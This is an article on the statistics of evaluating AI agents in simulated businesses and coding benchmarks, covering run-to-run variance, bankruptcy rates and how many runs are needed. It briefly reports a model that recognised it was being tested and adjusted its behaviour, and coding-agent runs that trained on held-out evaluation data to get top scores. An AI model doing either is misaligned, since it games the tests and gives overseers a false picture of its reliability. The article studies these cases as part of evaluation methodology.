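### Vending-Bench 2 today

The second version is harder because suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Models have still become much better at it. On Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra was first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-6 Sol then took second place in a new round of six runs per model. In that round, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

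These averages come with a ± figure, which allows a rough check for bankruptcies. If one run out of five ends at $0, the standard error is at least 25% of the average, and the standard deviation is larger still. For the ten best models on the September leaderboard, the ± figure was between 5% and 19% of the average. Whether that figure is a standard error or a standard deviation, none of those 50 runs can have ended at $0. Outright bankruptcy has evidently become uncommon for the best models in this simulation, though five runs per model would often miss a failure that happens one year in ten.

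A model that is cautious only because it has recognised the test may have a lower catastrophe rate in the simulation than in a real shop. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a post by Andon Labs. The model knew that it was in a test and remembered details from the published paper about how the simulator sets demand. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that complaints were exam questions, and it placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Small orders reduce profits, but they also make it harder to go bankrupt through overbuying.

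### Success on longer tasks

All runs of a simulated year are the same length, so they can't show directly how failure depends on length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared tasks of different lengths in *Beyond pass@1*. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, three times with each of two kinds of software around the model, for 23,392 attempts in total. They sorted the tasks by the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), up to 30 minutes (medium), up to two hours (long), and more than two hours (very long).

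With the simpler software, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the programming score fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Part of the reason for this gap is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how long it is for a model. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task that takes a person the same time may need 15 to 25.

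Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant hazard would predict. If each step has the same chance of failure, a task twice as long has a success rate of p², where p is the rate on short tasks, and a task four times as long has p⁴. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Applied to four of their models, the calculation gives this:

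| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |

Khanal and colleagues support their conclusion with Qwen3 30B's results on long tasks and Mistral Nemo's on medium tasks, both of which fall below the prediction. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, one of them only slightly, but eight of the ten did better than predicted on long tasks, some of them narrowly. The data therefore don't support a general rule that reliability falls faster than a constant hazard implies.

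Their explanation for the faster fall also fails, at least in its simple form. They suggest that errors are positively correlated because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. But if a task needs every step to succeed, positive correlation makes success more likely. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed in 81% of attempts when the failures are independent and in 90% when they always occur together, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts. This is the same effect as in the shop whose hazard falls because the weak cases drop out early. Persistence could still do harm in tasks where an agent can repair a single mistake but not a string of them, such as running a simulated shop, but the formula p^T doesn't describe those tasks.

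Differences in difficulty are a simpler explanation. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short attempts and 25% of its very long ones before finishing the first part of the task. If the tasks differed only in length, these rates should be about the same, so the very long tasks seem to be harder from the start.

### What the meltdown rate measures

Khanal and colleagues also looked for *meltdowns*, moments at which an agent stops working coherently. On very long tasks, they found meltdowns in 19% of attempts by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of those by MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models in the study. No other model had a rate above 4% in any group of tasks. They attribute the higher rates to the complicated strategies that strong models try, which sometimes end in calling the same tool again and again with small changes. Weak models, they say, follow simple routines and fail without melting down.

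The measure behind these numbers can't detect such a spiral. It computes the entropy of the last five tool calls, which measures how mixed they are. Five calls to the same tool have an entropy of 0, and five calls to five different tools have 2.32 bits. An attempt counts as a meltdown if the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. An agent that keeps calling one tool with slightly different inputs scores 0, so its attempt isn't counted as a meltdown.

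An agent can exceed 1.711 bits only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls, because three tools give at most 1.52 bits. A confused agent may well do that, but so may a competent one that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, writes a correction and runs the tests. Strong models may have a high meltdown rate because they use more of their tools, which would explain the pattern without any spirals.

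Comparing DeepSeek V3's flagged attempts with its other attempts at the same tasks would help decide between the explanations. If the flagged attempts fail much more often, the measure is detecting something harmful. If they succeed about as often, the 19% mostly counts varied work. Until someone makes that comparison, testers should not use the entropy threshold to define catastrophe.

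## Reading a single score: how far it can lie from the median

A single score is one draw from the outcome distribution. The shape of that distribution determines how far the score can fall from the median, and one score contains almost no information about the shape.

### Three shops with the same median

Here are three invented shops. Each has ten equally likely results for the year, in thousands of dollars:

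| Shape | Ten equally likely results | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Skewed | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 12, 15, 21, 32 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Two groups | 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

In the symmetric shop, no run ends more than $2,000 from the median, so a single score is a rough but fair description. In the skewed shop, a few excellent years pull up the average, and seven runs in ten end below it. One run in ten ends $22,000 above the median. (Skew can also go the other way, with a few very bad years.)

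The shop with two groups of runs goes bankrupt in 10% of them. The other 90% end at about $10,000, practically on the median, while the bankrupt runs end about $10,000 below it. A single run is therefore usually an excellent estimate of the median, but a run that ends near the median gives the tester no warning of the bankruptcies.

A tester who gets $10,000 can't tell which shop produced it. The probability of that result is 40% in the symmetric shop, 20% in the skewed one and 90% in the one with two groups, so the score is, if anything, evidence for the shop that can go bankrupt.

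Real systems can come close to the symmetric case. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that followed the task's rules, each combination's mean and median scores differed by at most 0.0025, and the standard deviation of a typical combination's scores was 0.0107.

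Results in simulated businesses are usually much further apart. Fan and colleagues found that, for the 14 models that never went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench, the median ratio of the best of five years to the worst was 2.76. For Qwen3.7-Max, whose best year ended with ¥358,790, the ratio was 57. Eight of the 18 models made a profit in some years and a loss in others, so whether a single result showed a profit or a loss was partly luck for those models.

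### A lucky run of a weak model

A single run can also make a weak model look strong. Suppose another model goes bankrupt in 90% of its runs and ends with $10,000 in the other 10%. Its median is $0 and its mean is $1,000, but a tester who runs it once has a 10% chance of seeing the same $10,000 that the better model usually earns.

The more common weak models are, the less a tester can trust that $10,000. If the tester picks at random from equal numbers of weak and better models, 90% of the $10,000 results come from the better ones. If weak models are nine times as common, only half do. If ten weak models get one run each, there is a 65% chance that at least one ends with $10,000.

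*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model three attempts, all with the same seed, at running a simulated software start-up for 500 days, starting with $1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.31 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. With a bankruptcy counted as $0, its mean is $3.77 million and its median is $0. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs but never finished with more than $365,346.

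The main chart in CEO-Bench shows only each model's best run, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol in second place. Chen and colleagues also publish all three runs and the number of bankruptcies, so readers can find the failures that the chart leaves out.

A best result also tends to improve with the number of attempts. The weak shop's best result is $10,000 in 10% of tests with one run, 27% with three and 65% with ten. Comparing best runs is therefore fair only if every model had the same number of attempts, and even then it favors models whose results vary a lot.

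Some runs score very high because they break the rules, not because they are lucky. In the flight-delay task, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation, and these ten runs produced the seven highest scores. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka removed the ten runs, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695, while the spread between the averages of the six combinations barely changed. Testers should therefore read the logs of unusually good runs as carefully as those of bad ones.

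### One run each and the wrong winner

Model A earns $10,000 in 90% of its runs and collapses to $0 in the other 10%, for a mean of $9,000. Model B earns $9,500 in every run. Although B has the higher mean, a tester who runs each model once will see A come out ahead 90% of the time.

More runs correct this only if the tester summarises them in a suitable way. With fewer than 20 runs per model, a single collapse is enough to pull A's average below B's, so A leads on the average only if it never collapses. On the median, A leads unless it collapses in more than half of its runs:

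| Runs per model | A ahead on the average | A ahead on the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 48% | 99.7% |

With five runs each, A still has the better average more often than not. It has the better median almost every time, and more runs make this more certain.

Whether A should rank first depends on the purpose of the test. A will finish ahead of B in nine years out of ten, so one run of each is a decent guide to which model will probably have more money after a given year, but not to which earns more on average or which is safer. A company with a thousand independent shops would earn about $500 more per shop with B. The owner of a single shop has to decide whether an extra $500 in most years is worth a 10% risk of ending with nothing.

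Comparing single runs can also favour the model with the lower average. If each of GPT-5.6 Sol's three CEO-Bench runs is paired with each of Qwen 3.7 Max's, Qwen is ahead in six of the nine pairs because it never went bankrupt, even though Sol's average is more than ten times Qwen's. Three runs are too few to estimate either average well, but they show that a rare success can affect a ranking in the same way as a rare collapse.

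Ordinary variation can also reverse a ranking, even without any collapses. In the flight-delay task, a larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average than a smaller one from the same family, a difference of about seven standard errors. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that if each model were run once, the smaller one would score higher 28% of the time. They also compared different agents that used the same model, averaging three runs of each. The weaker agent had the higher average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

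### Mean, median and worst run

The median has a good reputation because a few extreme results can't distort it. For the same reason it is a poor measure of rare catastrophes. These are the figures for a shop that earns $10,000 whenever it avoids bankruptcy:

| Bankruptcy rate | Mean | Median | Chance that the worst of five runs is $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0% |
| 10% | $9,000 | $10,000 | 41% |
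| 40% | $6,000 | $10,000 | 92% |
| 60% | $4,000 | $0 | 99% |

Until the bankruptcy rate reaches 50%, the median is the same as that of a shop that never fails. The mean falls, but a mean of $9,000 could also come from a safe shop with slightly lower sales. The worst run doesn't show how often the shop goes bankrupt, and it depends on the number of runs, since a shop with a 10% bankruptcy rate will probably never go bankrupt if it is run only five times.

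The choice of the median affects published scores as well. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, ran some agents three times on every task and reports the median run of each task. If an agent fails a task with probability q, the median of three runs is a failure only when at least two of them fail, which has probability

3q² − 2q³.

When q = 10%, the median run fails only 2.8% of the time, so nearly three quarters of the failures disappear from the reported result. Rare successes disappear in the same way, which may explain why Hy3, the weakest agent, scored 9.76% on its median runs but 11.16%, 12.05% and 12.17% in its three rounds. The median run is a reasonable choice for testing typical performance, but anyone looking for rare failures also needs the other two runs.

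Averages can hide large differences in safety. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 finished with an average of ¥259,000 and Claude Opus 4.6 with ¥258,000, but Opus 4.7 never went bankrupt, while Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its five runs. If the bankrupt runs ended with almost nothing, the three surviving runs of Opus 4.6 averaged about ¥430,000. Someone who saw one run of each model would therefore probably prefer Opus 4.6, and someone who saw only the averages would consider the models about equal. With so few runs, the difference in bankruptcies could be luck, but a cautious buyer would want to investigate it.

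The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when each model has more outcomes. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies run by AI models into one market for 500 simulated days and collected 24 outcomes for each model. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost $114,500 on average and went bankrupt once. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks one place lower because it lost $119,790 on average, although it never went bankrupt. One bankruptcy in 24 outcomes is weak evidence that DeepSeek's model is riskier, and a difference of about $5,000 in average losses is hardly better evidence that it manages a company better.

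### A profitable average with two bankruptcies in it

A model can average a profit even when several of its runs end in bankruptcy. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated vending business modelled on Vending-Bench, in which a model goes bankrupt when its total loss reaches $500. In the version without special incidents such as machine faults, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro averaged a profit of $495 for the year over five seeds. Three of its runs recovered from early losses and two went bankrupt. Since the two bankrupt runs each lost about $500, the other three must have averaged a profit of nearly $1,160.

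Early in all five runs, the model kept trying to buy or stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots, which tied up its cash. It later found products that fit in three runs, but ran out of money in the other two. Each run had its own seed, so simulated demand may have contributed to the difference, along with the model's choices.

Cheng and colleagues also averaged the profit over all the days of the year, which gave −$10 for Doubao. This average shows that the business spent much of the year in loss, but it doesn't reveal the bankruptcies either, because a model that lost a little and recovered in every run could have the same average. A reader needs the separate runs or a count of bankruptcies to find the two failures.

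In a harder version with incidents, Hy3 Preview made an average profit of $1,555 but completed only one year out of five. The simulator usually stopped it because it had gone 20 days without a successful order. Kimi K2.6 completed every year and averaged $747. Hy3 Preview ranks higher because the simulation freezes the profit when a run stops, whereas a real owner with an empty machine would still have to pay rent.

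In the same version, GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 also had similar averages ($2,884 and $2,834) but very different spreads, even though both completed all five years. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about $360 for GLM 5.1 and $1,620 for Opus 4.6. A single run of GLM 5.1 would usually be close to its average, but a run of Opus 4.6 could easily differ from its average by more than half.

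### Similar best scores, different runs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, found large differences between runs in office work. Their agents use a web browser to operate real business software, and the score is the weighted share of checks that the finished work passes. One task is to approve an expense claim, record and pay the bill in an accounting program, and log the work in a third program. Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro each attempted it three times:

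| Model | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Gemini | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Doubao | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Qwen and Gemini have similar best scores, but Qwen's median is 0.70 and Gemini's is 0.10. Gemini and Doubao look identical after two runs but very different after the third. On another task, handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. The testers reset the software to the same state before every run, so they attribute the differences to the models' random choices.

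Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.80 on the expense claim, and SaaS-Bench presents its tie with Qwen as an example of two models with the same best score but different reliability. The data don't support this, because Opus attempted the task only once. Qwen's first run also scored 0.80, and nobody knows whether Opus would have scored 0.80 or 0.10 on a third run.

### When the bad runs go missing

Repeated runs help readers only if the testers report the bad ones. If a tester runs the shop ten times and publishes only the best result, readers learn less about the risk than they would from one run chosen in advance, because the best of ten will almost certainly be about $10,000 whether the bankruptcy rate is 0% or 50%. Replacing a bankrupt run with a new one because "something went wrong" has a similar effect.

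A scoring formula can also hide a failure even when the failed run stays in the results. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes this in EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which a model manages the finances of a small lender for up to 132 months. The score averages the monthly results until the run ends, so a bankrupt lender can still have a positive score. Suppose one lender averages $5 million a month on this measure and fails after 50 months, while another averages $4 million and survives all 132. The bankrupt lender gets the higher score. EnterpriseArena also reports the share of runs that survive, so readers who check both figures can see how often lenders fail.

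### Noise, or something users need to know

Testers can treat the spread between runs as noise that makes a model's ability harder to measure, and average more runs to reduce it. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of two or three percentage points in a coding test may be due to luck alone. Averages can be quite stable even when single results vary. In *Accelerate Bench*, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but the same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds. Yan and colleagues found that single runs of CEO Arena swapped some ranks, while the average of three runs with one seed reproduced the full ranking from the main test. Half-samples of the ten runs per model in *Business Arena* (2026) also gave similar rankings.

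*Same Agent, Different Score*, a programmer's account of testing small models on the text adventure game Zork, takes the other view, that "the distribution is the result, not a nuisance to be averaged away." Gemma 4 26B scored 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5, with a mean of 19 that no run produced. It took risks, went into a dangerous cellar early and died in four of its five games. Mistral Small 24B explored carefully and averaged 12, with a worst score of 5.

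For someone who has only one attempt, Mistral is the better choice only if the worst outcome is much worse than an ordinary poor one, as with bankruptcy. The programmer recommends Mistral in this case because its worst score was 5 and Gemma's was 0. But that difference hardly matters in a game, and Gemma scored 25 or more in three games out of five.

For catastrophes, the second view is right. Averaging more runs reduces the error in the estimate but doesn't make the system any safer. A single year in the invented shop has a standard deviation of $3,000, so the standard error of the average is $300 with 100 runs and $100 with 900. In both cases, the next run still has a 10% chance of bankruptcy. Stable rankings don't show that a model is safe either. A model that regularly goes bankrupt could rank first in every repeated test because its good years are so profitable.

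Some of the spread, however, is noise caused by faults in the test. In an earlier version of the Zork test, the software ended two of Gemma's five games by mistake. The model was collecting useful objects in a kitchen, and the software classified its long stay in one room as a loop. Gemma's average was 5 in that version and 19 after the programmer corrected the rule. Bad runs caused by the model's random choices belong in the results because those choices would also be present in normal use, while mistaken stops by the testing software would not.

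Users can sometimes protect themselves from bad runs. For the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making ten attempts, rejecting those that break the rules and keeping the program that does best on the evaluation data. Compared with a single attempt, the 5th percentile of the score rises by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076, so the main benefit is avoiding a poor result. This method depends on checking all ten programs before using one, so it wouldn't work for an agent running a real shop, where nobody can repeat the year ten times and keep the best outcome.

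## Choosing the number of runs

The right number of runs depends on what the tester wants to find out. For the invented shop that goes bankrupt in 10% of its years, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bankruptcy. Measuring the bankruptcy rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 runs, and so does showing that the shop fails more often than a rival with a rate of 2%. Ranking two models by average score can take a few runs or more than a thousand, depending on how far apart their averages are.

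These figures apply if the runs are independent and each has the same chance of ending in a catastrophe. Correlated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

### Seeing at least one catastrophe

If a run ends in a catastrophe with probability p, it avoids one with probability 1 − p. All of n independent runs avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one catastrophe is

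1 − (1 − p)^n.

To find the number of runs that gives a chance c, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and take logarithms:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For c = 95% and p = 10%, this is 2.996/0.1054 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 runs. Other rates give these numbers:

| Catastrophe rate | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
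| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so a 95% chance of seeing the catastrophe at least once requires about 3/p runs. A catastrophe that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many runs.

The tester doesn't know p in advance, so the formula has to use the smallest rate that would change a decision. If a buyer would accept a bankruptcy rate of 2% but not 10%, the tester plans for 10%.

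Published simulations often have too few runs to reveal a rare catastrophe reliably. YC-Bench and CEO-Bench each ran every model three times. Three runs have at least an even chance of including a bankruptcy only if the bankruptcy rate is about 21% or higher. At a rate of 10%, there is a 73% chance that none of the three ends in bankruptcy.

### When every run ends well

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the rate after a series of clean runs. The limit is the rate at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

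upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One run without a catastrophe rules out almost nothing, because even a simulated shop that goes bankrupt in 95% of year-long runs will survive one run in twenty on average.

The last column uses a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, the left side is close to −np, so p is about 3/n. The rule comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical journal paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 observations, though with 20 it is off by only one percentage point.

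Eypasch wrote for surgeons who reported that nothing had gone wrong in their operations. In the published series of keyhole operations he examined, no patient died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule of three, those results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. The second figure is higher because that series had fewer patients, so it doesn't show that its surgeons were more dangerous.

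*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes the same problem with robots. To pass an exam, a robot skill had to make 100 attempts without a safety abort, such as dropping an object or leaving the work area. A skill that aborts in 1% of attempts passes 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 2% passes 13% of the time. The researchers later tested four skills that had narrowly failed, giving each 300 new attempts. Two of these had aborted once in the exam. One turned out to have an abort rate near zero, so it had probably been unlucky, and the other had a rate of about 1%. The remaining two skills had rates of 3% to 4%. Another skill, which had passed the exam, later aborted in use.

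The paper gives an upper bound of 3.6% after 100 clean attempts, while the table above gives 3.0%. Both are correct. The paper's figure is the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The table's figure is a one-sided bound, which allows the full 5% chance of error at the top.

An upper bound is pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this can distort comparisons. Suppose one model has no bankruptcies in five runs and another has two in 20. Comparing the first model's upper bound of 45% with the second's observed rate of 10% sets a worst case against an average. The like-for-like comparison is between the two upper bounds, 45% and 28%.

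Adding bounds together also makes the estimate more pessimistic. If 30 runs contain no bankruptcy, fraud, empty warehouse or missed tax payment, each of the four has a bound of 9.5%, and the sum is 38%. But the bound for at least one of the four happening in a run is still 9.5%, because none of them happened in any of the 30 runs.

### How much a clean record should change a mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by asking how probable a result is under each of two hypotheses. Suppose a shop's bankruptcy rate is either 10% or 1%. The probability of five runs without a bankruptcy is 59% if the rate is 10% and 95% if it is 1%. Five clean runs therefore multiply the odds that the rate is 10% by 0.59/0.95, or 0.62, which is weak evidence for the lower rate. It takes 25 clean runs to cut those odds to a tenth.

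In a short test, a bankruptcy is much stronger evidence than a clean record. Exactly one bankruptcy in five runs multiplies the odds that the shop is the risky kind by nearly seven. With 30 runs, a clean record is the stronger evidence, cutting those odds by a factor of 17. A single bankruptcy in 30 runs multiplies them by 0.63, which slightly favours the safe kind, because a shop with a 10% rate would usually have gone bankrupt more than once.

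Kaur found the same reversal in tests that send a model 520 harmful requests. If the model complies either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence about which rate is right, on a logarithmic scale, as a single harmful reply. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record only cuts the odds of the higher rate to 0.77 times their former value, and one harmful reply would be stronger evidence. How much a clean record should reassure us therefore depends on whether the test was long enough that we would expect a risky system to produce the catastrophe.

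### Estimating the rate

The observed rate is the number of catastrophes divided by the number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives its variance over n independent runs as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability of a catastrophe in one run. The standard error is the square root of this variance. For the shop with a 10% rate, it is 13 percentage points with five runs, 5.5 with 30 and 1.7 with 300.

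A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. To get it down to five points, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 139 runs.

When catastrophes are rare, an error of five percentage points is far too large, and the error relative to the rate matters more. This relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of catastrophes. With ten expected catastrophes, the error is about a third of the rate. Seeing ten takes about 100 runs at a rate of 10% and about 1,000 at a rate of 1%.

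More runs improve the estimate only for the conditions tested. Milletarì and Kundu point out that testers can make the error for the tested tasks as small as they like without learning more about the tasks they left out. For example, a thousand runs in one simulated town can give a very precise bankruptcy rate, but only for that town.

The variance formula contains the true rate, which the tester doesn't know. Testers often substitute the observed rate, but this fails badly with few runs. If no run ended in a catastrophe, the observed rate is zero, and so is the margin of error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found zero-width intervals like this on a real benchmark of 20 questions. They also simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 data points, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

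They compare several better methods. These are the 95% intervals for a test of ten runs:

| Method | No catastrophe | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | −9% to 29% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 2% to 40% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.2% to 28% | 2% to 41% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 0.3% to 45% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. For a catastrophe rate, the extra width is arguably an advantage. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, while the other two reach 95% only on average over many rates. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both the Wilson and exact intervals, so there is little reason to use the formula that produces 0% ± 0%. The choice among the Wilson, Bayesian and exact intervals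 matters much less, since each is around 40 percentage points wide after one catastrophe in ten runs.

### Comparing two models' rates

A comparison needs more runs because both rates are uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard error of a difference between two independent averages. For two catastrophe rates p₁ and p₂, with n runs of each model, it is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

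By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed one below the line half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% *power*, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

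For rates of 10% and 2%, this comes to 135 runs of each model. A slightly more careful version, which pools the two rates when it tests for a difference, gives 138:

| Rates to tell apart | Runs of each model, about |
|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 30 |
| 10% and 2% | 140 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

These are approximations. An exact test is safer when catastrophes are few, and it would need about 160 runs of each model to distinguish a 10% catastrophe rate from a 2% rate.

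With five runs each, one model has to fail at least four times, and the other never, for the difference to be significant in an exact test. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 went bankrupt twice and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, a difference far too small to be significant. If the two models were equally reliable and had two bankruptcies between them, both would occur in the same model's runs 44% of the time. With 30 runs each, a model would need at least six bankruptcies to be significantly worse than one that had none.

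### Rankings settle sooner than rates

Comparing models by average score can take far fewer runs. In *Business Arena*, each of 15 models ran an international wholesale shop ten times in the same simulated world. Each run started with $80,000 and lasted 30 simulated days. To check the ranking, the researchers randomly split every model's ten runs into two sets of five, ranked the models separately on each set and compared the two rankings. They repeated this 50,000 times. The average rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means an identical order, and the same three models ranked highest in 98.7% of the splits.

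The rankings are stable because the models are so far apart. Their average final worth runs from $20,856 to $188,488, while the standard deviation between runs of the same model is between about $19,000 and $67,000. The researchers also calculated *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. If r is the reliability of one run, the average of k runs has a reliability of

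k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

The measured reliability of a single run was 0.626, which implies a reliability of 0.893 for the average of five runs and 0.944 for the average of ten. Going from one run to five therefore improves reliability much more than going from five to ten.

High reliability across the whole field doesn't settle the order of close neighbours. With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a difference d between the averages, 80% power takes about 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²)/d² runs of each model. Suppose the published figures for Business Arena were the true ones. Then 13 runs would be enough to separate GPT-5.6 Sol, in second place, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, in fourth. It would take about 136 to separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from Sol at the top, and about 1,200 to separate Sol from Claude Fable 5, which is less than $5,000 behind. (Bjarnason and colleagues give a table of required runs for coding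 tests, where small differences in average scores raise the same problem.)

The ten runs are much less informative about losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average, ended one run below its starting capital, and the exact 95% interval for its loss rate is 0.3% to 45%. Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 never lost money, but their intervals reach 31%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sol had the same loss rate and one loss between them, that loss would be Gemini's half the time.

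The researchers say that a useful agent must preserve capital consistently, and they count four models that did so in every run. The requirement is sensible, but ten runs can't show which of the leading models meet it. Ten runs can only expose extreme cases, such as MiniMax M2.5, which lost money in all ten and so has a loss rate of at least 69%. Losing any amount of money is also a mild catastrophe, and testing the leading models for a more severe one, such as losing half the capital, would probably take many more runs.

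### Why the worst run gets worse

The worst result can only stay the same or fall as testers add runs. Suppose a shop never goes bankrupt and its yearly results follow a bell curve around $10,000 with a standard deviation of $1,500. Although the shop's risks stay the same, the worst result averages about $8,300 with five runs, $6,900 with 30 and $6,200 with 100.

Models can't be compared by their worst result if they have different numbers of runs. If one of two identical models is run five times and the other 30 times, each of the 35 results is equally likely to be the lowest. The model with 30 runs will therefore have the lowest result, and look less safe, 86% of the time (30/35).

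Having only one run also gave the human player in Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench an advantage in the ranking by worst result. If nine models with five runs each and a person with one run all drew their results from the same distribution, the person would rank first 58% of the time. If everyone had one run, the person would rank first 10% of the time.

By the same reasoning, the chance that the next run will be worse than all n runs so far is 1/(n + 1), as long as ties are impossible. A company that has seen five runs of a model should expect a one-in-six chance that its first real year will be worse than all five.

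If one model has 30 runs and another has five, testers can compare their worst results fairly by drawing many random sets of five from the 30 runs and averaging the worst result of each set. It is usually better to compare the share of runs that crossed a fixed threshold, because extra runs make that share more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

### When to stop

The simplest *stopping rule* is to choose the number of runs beforehand and complete them all. The formulas for the intervals above rely on this rule and can give wrong answers if the results influence when the tester stops.

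One tempting rule is to keep going until the first catastrophe and then divide one by the number of runs. For the shop with a 10% rate, this gives an average estimate of 26%. In one test out of ten, the very first run goes bankrupt and the estimate is 100%. In general, the average estimate is

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p),

which for a true rate of 1% comes to 4.7%. The estimate is too high on average because every such series ends with a catastrophe.

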